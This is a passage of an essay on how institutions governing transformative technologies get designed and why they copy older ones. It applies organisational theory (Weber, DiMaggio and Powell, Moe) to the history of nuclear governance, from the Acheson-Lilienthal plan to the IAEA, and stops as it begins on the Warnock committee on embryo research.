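# Institutions for governing transformative technologies: who would run them, and would they copy existing ones?

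## What is being asked, and why new institutions resemble old ones

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change the economy, security or way of life of whole societies. People expected this of nuclear energy in the 1940s and expect it of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now. Governing such a technology means deciding who may build, test, release or stop it. These decisions usually fall to an institution, meaning a lasting body or set of rules with binding authority. Governments have set up such institutions for atomic materials, medicines, aircraft and research on human embryos, and several are now setting them up for AI.

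Arguments about these bodies tend to conflate three questions: who runs them (career officials, scientists, company employees or a panel of citizens), whether they repeat an existing political or bureaucratic form, and which ethic guides them, or more exactly, which rule their members use to turn evidence and values into a decision. The answers can vary separately. A panel of citizens may follow the procedure of a court, and a ministry may switch from weighing costs against benefits to avoiding the worst outcome without reorganising. So the complaint that a proposed regulator would be "just another bureaucracy", even where it is true, addresses only the question about form.

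### What bureaucracy was for

The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) used "bureaucracy" to name a specific kind of organisation, one he found impressive on the whole, whereas the complaint uses the word as an insult. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) describes his model as a hierarchical, professional, rule-bound, impersonal, meritocratic and disciplined body of public servants. The model is an "ideal type", a deliberately pure version to compare with real offices.

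Weber's *Economy and Society* (1968 translation) lists the features of a bureaucracy. Written rules define what each office must do and what orders it may give. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and citizens can appeal a lower office's decision to a higher one. Officials work from files and keep the office separate from their household and public money separate from their own. They train in a speciality, work full time for a salary, and are appointed by a superior rather than elected. They apply general rules, which any suitably trained successor can learn.

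Most of these parts ruled out some older practice. European rulers had sold offices (in England, officers' commissions well into the nineteenth century), let officials keep whatever they collected above a fixed sum, and handed out rulings as favours. Elsewhere local notables ran public business in their spare time. Weber compared bureaucracy's advantage over these practices to that of machines over handwork. He listed speed, precision, continuity, and above all calculable rules, which officials apply "without regard for persons". Businesses wanted such rules because they could then predict what an office would decide, and democrats wanted them because equal treatment under general rules put an end to privilege. He was clear that people without property gained less, because they often needed a fair result in their own case, which a rule-bound office is bad at giving.

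His account already included new technology, arguing that railways and the telegraph partly required public administration and also made it possible to govern from the centre. In Persia, telegraph officials had orders to report events in the provinces directly to the Shah, bypassing the local authorities.

Weber's less flattering observations about bureaucracy matter more for a technology regulator. He argued that political masters, whether a parliament, a president or the people, are amateurs compared with trained officials, who protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. He also thought a fully built bureaucracy was almost impossible to destroy but easy to take over, since an occupying army has to replace only the top officials. When Bismarck resigned as Germany's chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had spent years making dependent on him carried on running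 their offices unconcerned.

The same apparatus will therefore serve a cautious ethic or a reckless one. On this account, officials can always justify their decisions by citing a norm or weighing ends against means, but the apparatus does not supply the ends. Weber expected that where the stated aim was as vague as "reasons of state", officials would interpret it to suit their own interest in power, and "safety" and "the public interest" are not much more precise.

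### Why founders copy

Weber argued that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior. By the same reasoning, he held that England bureaucratised late because its notables already administered the country rather well. If technical superiority were the whole explanation, a new agency would resemble old ones only to the extent that the old form suited its work.

This may not be the whole explanation, because a new institution can come to resemble old ones without anybody preferring the old form. Suppose a legislature has eight months to set up a regulator for something nobody has regulated before. The agency needs powers that judges will uphold, so the drafters copy wording from statutes that have survived litigation. Its budget comes with the treasury's reporting and audit rules. Nobody can say what good regulation of this technology looks like, so the drafters study the regulator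 they most admire. The agency needs staff at once, and the applicants bring habits from other agencies, law firms and laboratories. A few years later, the companies have built whole departments around the agency's procedures.

DiMaggio and Powell (1983, reprinted 2000), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, called this growing similarity "isomorphism" and separated three processes. Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by those an organisation depends on for money, permission or legitimacy, as with the court-proof wording and the audit rules. Legitimacy here means the standing that gives people a reason to accept a decision even when they disagree with it. Mimetic isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty, as with the admired regulator. Normative isomorphism comes from the professions, whose members learn the same methods in the same schools and carry them from employer to employer. DiMaggio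 and Powell thought that the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main cause of bureaucratisation. Paradoxically, in their view, managers who rationally try to change their organisations end up making them more alike.

Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the episodes behind the theory. WNET, New York's public television station, relied on public funding that the Reagan administration had cut, and it was under pressure not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. The episode illustrates the theory well, but it is a poor test because DiMaggio and Powell built the theory partly on it.

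In a lecture given forty years after the paper and also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*, Powell (2023) reduced the argument to a few conditions. Competition must not be so fierce that performance alone decides who survives. The organisations must belong to a well-structured field. And at least one of the three pressures must be at work: common regulation, success that is ambiguous or unpredictable, or a profession that is actively organising and certifying its members. A technology regulator easily meets most of these conditions. It usually has no competitors, and its successes are largely accidents that did not happen, which nobody can count. It is less clear that it belongs to a well-structured field, because in the first years of a technology there may be no community of regulators for it. The founders will then most likely borrow from whichever neighbouring field they happen to know.

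Powell also acknowledged that coercive isomorphism is hard to distinguish from dependence on whoever provides the money. He noted that the theory has no equivalent account of how established practices die out, and that it doesn't explain what happens when pressures conflict, for instance when two professions clash. Beckert (2010) adds that this school has concentrated on how institutions become similar and paid less attention to how they grow apart. This is a concern because researchers who look only for similarities will generally find some.

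*Decomposing Uncertainty and Its Effects on Imitation in Firm Exit Decisions* used 29 years of data on exits by private venture capital firms. It found that firms learn from watching one another leave, but that not every kind of uncertainty makes them imitate more. Venture capitalists are very different from legislators designing an agency, but the claim that legislators copy existing institutions because they don't know what else to do still needs evidence from the people who did the copying.

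New institutions may also copy only the formal structure of old ones. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (the offices, positions and programmes on its chart) from what its staff do all day. They argued that much of this structure reflects "myths", or shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has. Their examples include econometric analyses that possibly nobody reads, understands or believes. The analyses reassure investors, and after a failure managers can use them to show that they were prudent. An organisation that lacks the expected parts looks negligent and may lose support.

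Standard structures often fit the work badly, however, so managers "decouple" the two. They leave staff to sort out practical matters informally, and they describe goals as activities instead of results. A hospital's stated goal, for example, is to treat patients rather than to cure them. Inspection also becomes ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and government offices, and least common where customers can judge the product themselves. A safety regulator's output is hard to judge, like a school's. Meyer and Rowan did not call the practice fraud, and they took no position on whether it makes organisations less effective overall; mutual good faith may keep people working better than constant checking would. Their paper sets out propositions and suggests how to test them, but does not carry out the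 tests.

### How old institutions take on new work

An institution's first design tends to last, whatever the reason for it. Early choices make later departures harder, an effect called path dependence. The political scientist Paul Pierson illustrates it with an urn containing one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next is 2/3; if it is black, the chance of red is 1/3. The share of red balls eventually settles somewhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws have the most influence on where. In a regulatory system, every court ruling, trained inspector and company manual reinforces the existing design, as each added ball reinforces its colour. Weber observed that people's habit of following accustomed rules outlives the documents, and that those who restore order after a revolt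 do so by appealing to that habit.

Institutions do still change. Wolfgang Streeck, Kathleen Thelen and James Mahoney, who study gradual change, describe several ways in which institutions alter without anyone abolishing them, and two are common with technology. In layering, legislators add new rules to old ones that stay in force. American law from 1938 required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, and in 1962 Congress added a requirement to show that it worked. In conversion, people put existing rules to a different use. Thelen's best-known example is a German law of 1897 that gave craft chambers control over apprenticeships. A conservative government meant it to support small artisans against the labour movement. Over the following century the system came to train workers for heavy industry, and trade unions helped to run it.

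Mahoney and Thelen also explain when each kind of change is likely. If an institution's defenders can block its repeal and its rules leave little room for interpretation, reformers have to add to it, so layering is likely. If the defenders are weak and the rules are loosely worded, officials can turn the institution to new purposes. Loose wording is common in laws that predate a technology, and reinterpreting an old power is much faster than founding an agency.

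### Agencies that their opponents helped to design

Terry Moe's "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) argues that in the United States, interest groups fight over an agency's structure and politicians mostly respond to them. It therefore rejects, for that country, the assumption made so far that founders are trying, more or less sincerely, to build something that works. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes, condenses the paper with many quotations.

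The winning group, such as the supporters of strict regulation, knows that its opponents may hold power after the next election. It therefore protects the agency by constraining it with a detailed mandate, rigid procedures, few political appointees, and a professional staff who will resist interference. It would choose few of these things on technical grounds. The losing group still has enough votes to demand a share in the design, and it wants the agency to work badly. It asks for rights of appeal, chances to delay, easy access for politicians, and a duty on the agency to justify itself with "objective" assessments of consequences. The president, whom voters and historians will hold responsible for results, then adds another layer of control. Moe's cases include the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, where labour imposed mechanisms to force the agency to act and business obtained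 a fragmented set of offices. He thought that these first choices usually last longer and matter more than later ones.

A duty to weigh costs against benefits can thus enter a statute as a weapon, with no ethical conviction behind it. This links an institution's form to ethics more closely than Weber did. *Power and Political Institutions* argues more broadly that some institutions are good for some people and bad for others, depending on who could impose their will. Moe is responding to colleagues who treat institutions as voluntary cooperation that benefits everyone.

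Moe and the sociologists seem to contradict each other, because if every agency comes from a different bargain, agencies should not look alike. Both can be right if the bargainers choose from a common stock of parts. Hearings, appeals and advisory boards look alike everywhere, but the odd way one agency combines them reflects the conflict over its design. A bigger limitation is that Moe's three main cases are American regulators from the early 1970s, founded amid conflict between organised camps in a political system where a minority can block a bill at many points. A parliamentary majority that can legislate alone has less need to let its opponents shape the design, though the next majority can also undo its work more easily.

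Capture is a different idea, although people often use the word for any weak regulator. A captured regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. The economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman gave the standard explanation, which is that a few firms with a great deal at stake will organise to influence the regulator, while millions of consumers with a little at stake each will not. An industry may well want a strong agency if the agency keeps competitors out, whereas under Moe's bargain a hostile industry wants a weak one. Wikisum's notes on another of Moe's studies, about the National Labor Relations Board, record the objection that the economists' model relates resources to outputs without examining the political institutions in between. Industry's resources alone do not easily explain that episode, in which the president ignored business's suggestions for the board and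 nominated people more anti-union than anyone business had proposed. There are signs that business was uncomfortable with the result.

### What to expect of a new agency

| Explanation | What a new technology agency should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical superiority (Weber) | Like older agencies, as far as that form suits the work | Founders keep the form although a better one is at hand |
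| Isomorphism (DiMaggio and Powell) | Like the bodies its funders, models and staff come from, and more so each year | Agencies under the same pressures stay different for decades |
| Structures for show (Meyer and Rowan) | Well supplied with offices and reports, short of measured results | Officials publish their own error rates and drop procedures that fail |
| Path dependence | Loyal to early procedures after the reasons for them have gone | Legislators replace a core procedure quickly and cheaply |
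| Layering and conversion | Often no new agency, only new duties or new uses for an old one | Legislators repeal the old law and start again despite strong defenders |
| Structural bargaining (Moe, in Wikisum) | Full of rules that make sense only as protection or obstruction | Organised opponents exist, yet the agency has clear powers and few points of delay |
| Capture | Lenient to established firms, hard on newcomers | The agency repeatedly rules against the best-organised firms and the rulings stand |

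Several explanations can fit the same facts. An agency might have a director, a legal department and a public comment period because they work, because a court would require them, or because a trade association wanted time to object. The agency's organizational chart won't show which explanation is right, but the drafting history often will, through who proposed the feature, what reason they gave, and whether they supported or opposed the agency.

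### When copying is sensible

Copying existing institutions has practical advantages, so resemblance is not in itself a sign of failure. A procedure that other agencies have used for decades has had its worst faults exposed. Court rulings on borrowed statutory wording carry over with it, so officials and companies know how far an agency can go before a court stops it. A familiar form also makes hiring easier, because an agency that needs inspectors soon has to describe a job that some people already know how to do.

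These advantages hold only while the new technology shares the feature that made the old procedure work. Approval before sale suits drugs because the tablet in the pharmacy is the same as the tablet in the trial. If a maker alters its product every few weeks after approval, regulators using the copied procedure will still issue certificates, but the product on sale will no longer be the one they approved. The useful test is whether the new technology poses the problem that the procedure was originally designed to solve.

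### Five questions and four verdicts

Five questions make very different bodies comparable, from a treaty organisation to a company's safety board.

1. Where does its authority come from? It may rest on a statute, a treaty, an executive order, a contract or a company's own charter, and these differ greatly in how easily somebody can withdraw them.
2. Who staffs it? The answer shows which professions' habits it will inherit and who holds the expert's advantage over the political master.
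3. Who pays? Money is the usual channel for coercive pressure and one of the channels for capture.
4. By what rule does it decide? The rule in the founding text and the rule in daily use may differ.
5. Who can overrule it? A court, a minister, a board of directors and a later legislature will each give a losing party a different kind of second chance.

The answers place a body in one of four categories. It is *copied* if its founders created a fresh organisation for which the answers largely match those for an identifiable older one. It is *converted* if officials turned an existing body or power to a new use under the rules it already had. It is *layered* if somebody added new rules or duties to an arrangement that remains in force. It is *new* only if its authority, staffing or decision rule has no clear precedent; a new name or subject is not enough. Many bodies mix these categories, and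 they are classified by the part that holds the power to refuse. For example, an advisory office added to an old licensing law is layered, however unusual the office.

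## Nuclear energy: the plan for an international owner and the agencies built instead

The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month. The Manhattan Project, a secret wartime programme under army command, had built them. Nobody had decided who would run its plants in peacetime, or what to do when other countries learned to make bombs. In 1946 Congress created a civilian commission to run the plants. To deal with the spread of bombs to other countries, American officials proposed an international body that would own the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. That plan failed, and the body that governments founded eleven years later inspects the industry instead of owning it.

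*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Five consultants to the State Department wrote it in under eight weeks. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that owned dams and power stations and had a duty to develop a whole region. The proposed authority had a similar name and would also have combined ownership with development.

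### Why inspection alone would fail

Most people who thought about the problem in 1945 wanted nations to outlaw the bomb and let inspectors check compliance. The consultants started with the same idea and unanimously abandoned it, partly for technical reasons but mainly because of how they expected people to behave.

The technical problem was that the same plants can serve both power stations and bombs. Much of the process for making fuel and explosive is the same, so a lawful plant may differ from an unlawful one only in how its owner intends to use the product. Inspectors would have to watch each stage from mine to weapon, along every possible route, and know as much as the operators did. They would also have to keep up with new methods that a cheating operator had every reason to hide. An agency with no research of its own would soon fall behind, because its inspectors would not know how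 to look for a plant that used a process they had never heard of.

One diffusion plant, which separates out uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would check people as well as gauges, keep track of where scientists worked, and see industrial secrets. The consultants thought Americans would hate this as much as anyone. Good engineers would not want the job, which offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Each visit would imply that the host country might be cheating, and any bribe or threat to an inspector would become a diplomatic incident. A government that suspected its neighbour of secret work would also have a strong reason to start its own.

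The consultants proposed that only the Authority be allowed to mine uranium. Any other mine would then be a violation whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to find out what its owner intended, as they would if any country could mine for peaceful use. The same would hold for reactors that make plutonium, the other bomb material. Inspection would still be necessary, but the Authority's own geologists and engineers could do much of it in the course of other work. As the operator, the Authority could also choose ores, processes and plant layouts that were easy to audit.

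### What the Authority would own

Barnard and colleagues classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems, either as it stood or after small alterations. The problems were getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in sufficient quantity and quality, and turning these into a weapon. On this test the Authority would take over four things:

- prospecting, mining and refining of uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
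- enrichment, meaning any process that concentrates uranium-235
- reactors that make plutonium, and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives.

Such a monopoly seemed possible because uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich ores formed only under very special conditions. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process.

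Everything else would stay in national or private hands under light licensing. This covered radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors and, less comfortably, large power reactors running on "denatured" fuel. Denatured fuel is bomb material mixed with an additive that makes it unusable in weapons. Removing the additive takes a large plant and considerable skill. The Authority would lease out the fuel, and the lease would give its engineers a right to visit. The consultants thought a government that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs. They also calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about another from a dangerous one, so about half of any large nuclear power industry would belong to the Authority anyway.

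Denaturing was the weak part of this scheme. Within weeks of publication, it had raised enough questions that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, convened a group of the project's scientists to assess it, according to the State Department press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing was not technically possible, which is slightly too strong for uranium. Diluting uranium-235 with the more common uranium-238 does make it useless for bombs, and most power reactors now run on such a mixture. But some of the uranium-238 turns into plutonium inside the reactor, and nobody has found a practical additive that makes plutonium useless for bombs. Without denaturing, most power reactors would have been classed as dangerous, and the Authority would have owned far more than half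 of the industry.

The consultants expected the line to move and wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it. To do this, the Authority had to know more than any government, so they gave it a monopoly on explosives research. Its staff would then have had the advantage over every government that experts have over the politicians they answer to. As a modest and familiar check, a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority roughly as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget oversaw American agencies. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court.

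They also planned for the possibility that the arrangement would collapse. An international guard could not defend a plant against the country it stood in, so the charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations. A government that seized those on its territory would then gain no lead, because others could seize theirs. The obvious drawback was that countries unable to make bomb material would gain the means to do so.

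### Baruch's version and the Soviet answer

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a body of twelve states. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority but emphasised punishment. It listed five offences, from possessing a bomb to wilfully interfering with the Authority's work, and called for penalties as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto Security Council action. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic cases, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving too little time for a long debate.

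Zaidi and Dafoe list two further changes, making a survey of Soviet resources the first step and shifting mining and refining to private industry. The documents don't support either claim very well. The consultants had already insisted that the Authority start with raw materials, and Baruch said in his speech that the form of control could vary from deposit to deposit. But the order of steps mattered a great deal to Moscow. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to give up both while the United States kept its bombs. The well-meaning first draft already contained these terms, whether or not they amounted to a trap.

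Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order, with a ban first and control afterwards. His draft treaty, summarised in the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (Papers Past), would have required governments to destroy existing bombs, which only the United States had, within three months and to pass laws setting penalties within six. In July he said that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to another press report, *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past).

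The Soviet position then softened. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. In cables that November, Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies, according to the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center). By the final session, Gromyko had accepted that these bodies could make day-to-day decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946), reporting for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the veto over punishment the only major point still in dispute.

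On 30 December 1946, ten states on the commission voted for a report that followed Baruch's principles, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote settled little, because the commission could only recommend, and its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, calls the plan "a dead letter by early 1947". Talks continued until they were suspended in November 1949, although the negotiators had admitted to a stalemate in May 1948 (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). By the time of the suspension, the General Assembly had endorsed the majority plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a chronology from ICAAD, and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

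### The American commission

Congress fought in the first half of 1946 over who would control atomic energy at home. The army backed one bill, while a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon put civilians in charge. McMahon's side won, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act that August. Scientists who favoured international control spent much of their effort that year lobbying for civilian control instead.

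The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Lilienthal, its first chairman, and Oppenheimer, who chaired its scientific advisers, had both helped design the international owner. The Act also gave the federal government ownership of fissionable material and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The consultants had wanted to give the United Nations similar ownership.

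Little changed below the five commissioners. The reformers had won the argument over who should be in charge, but the government still wanted bombs, and only the Manhattan Project's contractors knew how to make them. When the commissioners took over the project's sites on 1 January 1947, they kept those contractors in place. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The armed forces kept some influence through a liaison committee. If anything, secrecy grew stricter, because the Act restricted all information about designing weapons and producing fissionable material from the moment anyone thought of it, unless the Commission chose to release it.

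The conflict of duties began with a second Atomic Energy Act in 1954, which allowed private companies to own reactors under licence and made the Commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it. Within two years, the duties conflicted over Fermi 1, an experimental breeder reactor that a group of utilities applied to build between Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked the evidence to say it could operate there without danger to the public. The commissioners withheld this advice from the public and issued a construction permit. Labour unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

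Congress had ordered the Commission to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it. Its members promoted it at the expense of regulation, but they might have done so even if no company had lobbied them, so "capture" may not be the right word.

Pressure for a split built up in the early 1970s. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had failed to apply the new environmental law properly. Long hearings on emergency cooling systems then revealed that some of the Commission's own experts doubted its safety rules. The 1973 oil embargo added to the pressure, because the White House then wanted one agency to develop every source of energy. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 satisfied both the critics and the White House by abolishing the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection. Weapons,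 laboratories and reactor development went to a separate agency, which Congress merged into the Department of Energy in 1977.

The split removed the conflict of duties but changed little else. The new regulator had five commissioners and kept the old regulatory staff and rulebook. It still decides under the 1954 Act, which requires "adequate protection" of the public. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that the commissioners may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when deciding whether to require more. The agency therefore uses two decision rules, a safety minimum and a cost-benefit test for anything beyond it. In 2024 Congress moved slightly back towards promotion by telling the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing does not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

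### The agency in Vienna

President Eisenhower revived the international idea in a much smaller form in December 1953. He asked governments to contribute nuclear material to an agency that would share it out for peaceful purposes. His proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute came into force in July 1957. The material bank was never used on a large scale, and the agency developed an inspectorate instead. Today's proposals for an "IAEA for AI" generally refer to that inspectorate.

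The IAEA's statute gave it the same two tasks that Congress had given the American commission three years earlier. It must "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, so far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Nobody has split these duties between two agencies, as Congress did in 1974, and there is a fairly good reason for keeping them together. Many poorer members value the IAEA mainly for its help with medicine, farming and power, and might be less willing to accept its inspectors without that help. Promotion is also less dangerous at the IAEA than it was at the American commission, because the IAEA does not license reactors.

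A Board of Governors, now 35 states, makes most of the decisions. Each outgoing board designates some of the next members, mainly the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all member states elects the rest. No state has a veto on the Board. When the Board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council and the General Assembly. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and its five permanent members can each veto them. Gromyko had offered a very similar arrangement in December 1946, with inspections decided by majority vote and punishment subject to veto.

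"Safeguards" are the Agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. At first they applied to individual items. If one country sold another a reactor, the two could ask the Agency to monitor that reactor and its fuel, but the arrangement did not cover a second reactor that the buyer built alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, widened the coverage to whole countries. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China). Every other party promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use.

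The method resembles a bank audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count and weigh it, seal containers, install cameras and look for missing amounts. They look above all for a missing "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The method is good at showing whether declared material is still there, but much worse at finding material that a government never declared.

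Iraq exploited this gap. It had joined the treaty, and Agency inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad without finding anything wrong with its accounts. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the Agency sweeping rights to search the country. Inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, which included electromagnetic separation, a method used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War that most experts considered obsolete. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that the inspectors had no routine reason to enter.

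The consultants of 1946 had predicted roughly this sort of failure, though the danger they feared was a new technique that inspectors would not recognise. Iraq used an old technique undetected for years because inspectors went to the places where it had declared material. The Agency had a legal right to ask for "special inspections" elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used this right to search for undeclared work.

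The Board responded in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each country can add to its safeguards agreement. A government that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, on fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. It must admit inspectors to many more places, usually at a day's notice and sometimes within two hours. Inspectors may also wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium and plutonium. The requirement to report on mines returns to an idea from 1946, when the consultants wanted control to begin at the mine. Full safeguards under the treaty begin only after a plant has purified the uranium.

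Countries can choose whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have brought it into force. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021, and stopped each time during a dispute with Western governments.

North Korea shows most clearly what the Agency can and cannot do. In 1992 inspectors' samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had made. The Board demanded access to two further sites in 1993, and North Korea refused. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had supplied the early warning that the 1946 consultants wanted from a control system, more than a decade before the test, but governments did not manage to act on it. The Agency's work was far easier in South Africa, where the government was willing to cooperate. South Africa had secretly built six bombs, but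 it dismantled them, joined the treaty in 1991 and let the Agency check its records and sites.

### The five answers

| | Atomic Development Authority (1946 plan) | US Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A treaty under the United Nations | Acts of Congress, 1946 and 1954 | Acts of Congress, 1954 and 1974 | The 1957 statute, plus an agreement with each inspected country |
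| Staff | Scientists, engineers and managers from many countries | Civil servants, with contractors running the plants | Engineers and lawyers, at first from the old commission | International officials, many from national nuclear programmes |
| Who pays | Member states, with income from sales and leases | Congress | Congress, which recovers most of the cost from licence holders | Member states |
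| Decision rule | Keep every major step towards a bomb in international hands and leave the rest free | Weapons first, later also growth of the industry with acceptable safety | Adequate protection at any cost, then costs against benefits | Confirm that material stays in peaceful use |
| Who can overrule it | A UN organ, with no veto over punishment in Baruch's version | The president, Congress and the courts | Congress and the courts | The Board over its staff; only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions |
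| Form | New | Copied | Copied | Layered |

The American commission inherited its plants, but its five commissioners held the power to refuse. Congress copied this arrangement from the independent multi-member commissions it had been setting up since 1887, when it created one for the railways. The IAEA's conference, board and secretariat also follow a pattern common among UN agencies. However, its power to withhold a clean report grew as governments added the 1970 treaty and then the 1997 protocol to existing rules, which stayed in force.

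### Rivalry or habit?

Only the Authority was a new kind of organisation, and governments never built it. One explanation is that the superpowers were rivals, and neither would give up the bomb or trust the other's intentions. The alternative is that diplomats and officials were too used to existing kinds of organisation to accept such an unfamiliar one.

Ten of the twelve states on the commission voted for an international agency that would itself manage the crucial plants. This suggests that habit was not the cause, since it should have led delegates to object to the agency's form, though most of the ten had little to give up because they had no nuclear industry. In the end, Gromyko attacked the loss of the veto. Within a week of Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946) had already pointed to the difficulty, describing an authority "to which every State must surrender sovereign rights".

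Stalin's decisions are better evidence. In August 1945, seven months before the consultants reported, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either. A diplomat's late recollection deserves some suspicion, but the date of the programme supports it. In Washington, many officials thought that a demobilising country needed the bomb to deter the Soviet army. They also expected to keep their lead for years, so they saw no urgent need to bargain it away.

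The best argument against blaming the plan's failure on rivalry alone is that the Americans negotiated badly. Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for its authors, and then staked the talks on the veto. Wallace thought the veto meaningless here, since once a country broke the treaty the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war. Wu faults the American side for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The same criticism applies to the consultants. They treated the timing of the American handover as a matter for later bargaining, which would affect whether nations accepted the plan but not whether it worked. For a country without a bomb, the timing was the main issue. Their reasoning was also somewhat circular, because the Authority would be safe only by removing national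 rivalry, which it could not do until the rivals agreed to it.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe these blunders at length but still call the failure "overdetermined". They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have saved the plan unless circumstances had been very different, for example if there had been less conflict over Europe and Asia or if someone had succeeded Stalin in 1945. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

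Later events offer a rough second test of whether rivalry or habit better explains the Authority's failure. An international inspectorate was still new in the 1950s and 1960s, but by then both superpowers had bombs, intended to keep them, and wanted to stop others from getting any. On those terms they agreed to the IAEA and later to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rivals' interests had changed much more than officials' habits, so rivalry looks like the better explanation. Habit explains more about the American agencies, where Congress could legislate without Soviet consent. Congress put a civilian commission in charge of the wartime contractors, and when it abolished that commission 28 years later, it replaced it with another of the same size.

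## Human embryo research: a licensing authority with a lay majority

In July 1978, Lesley Brown gave birth in Oldham, England, to the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in a dish and place the embryo in the womb. IVF often produced more embryos than doctors transferred, and researchers wanted to study the rest. Almost no British law covered embryos outside the body.

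Unlike the nuclear negotiators of 1946, who had disagreed mainly about power, people in Britain disagreed about whether embryo research was right or wrong, and more evidence was unlikely to bring them together. In July 1982 ministers appointed a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to consider the problem. Six of the other members were doctors, and a seventh, Anne McLaren, studied mammalian embryos. The rest included lawyers, social workers and a professor of theology. Two years later the committee published the Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), usually called the Warnock report.

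### Why fourteen days

Many people wanted the committee to say when human life begins. Its members declined, because they thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. They asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo, and agreed that it should have a special status, though not necessarily that of a child or adult. The law already took roughly this view of embryos in the womb, protecting them in some respects without giving them a right to life. Thirteen of the sixteen members concluded that researchers could use embryos under licence if the research could not achieve its purpose with animals or in some other way.

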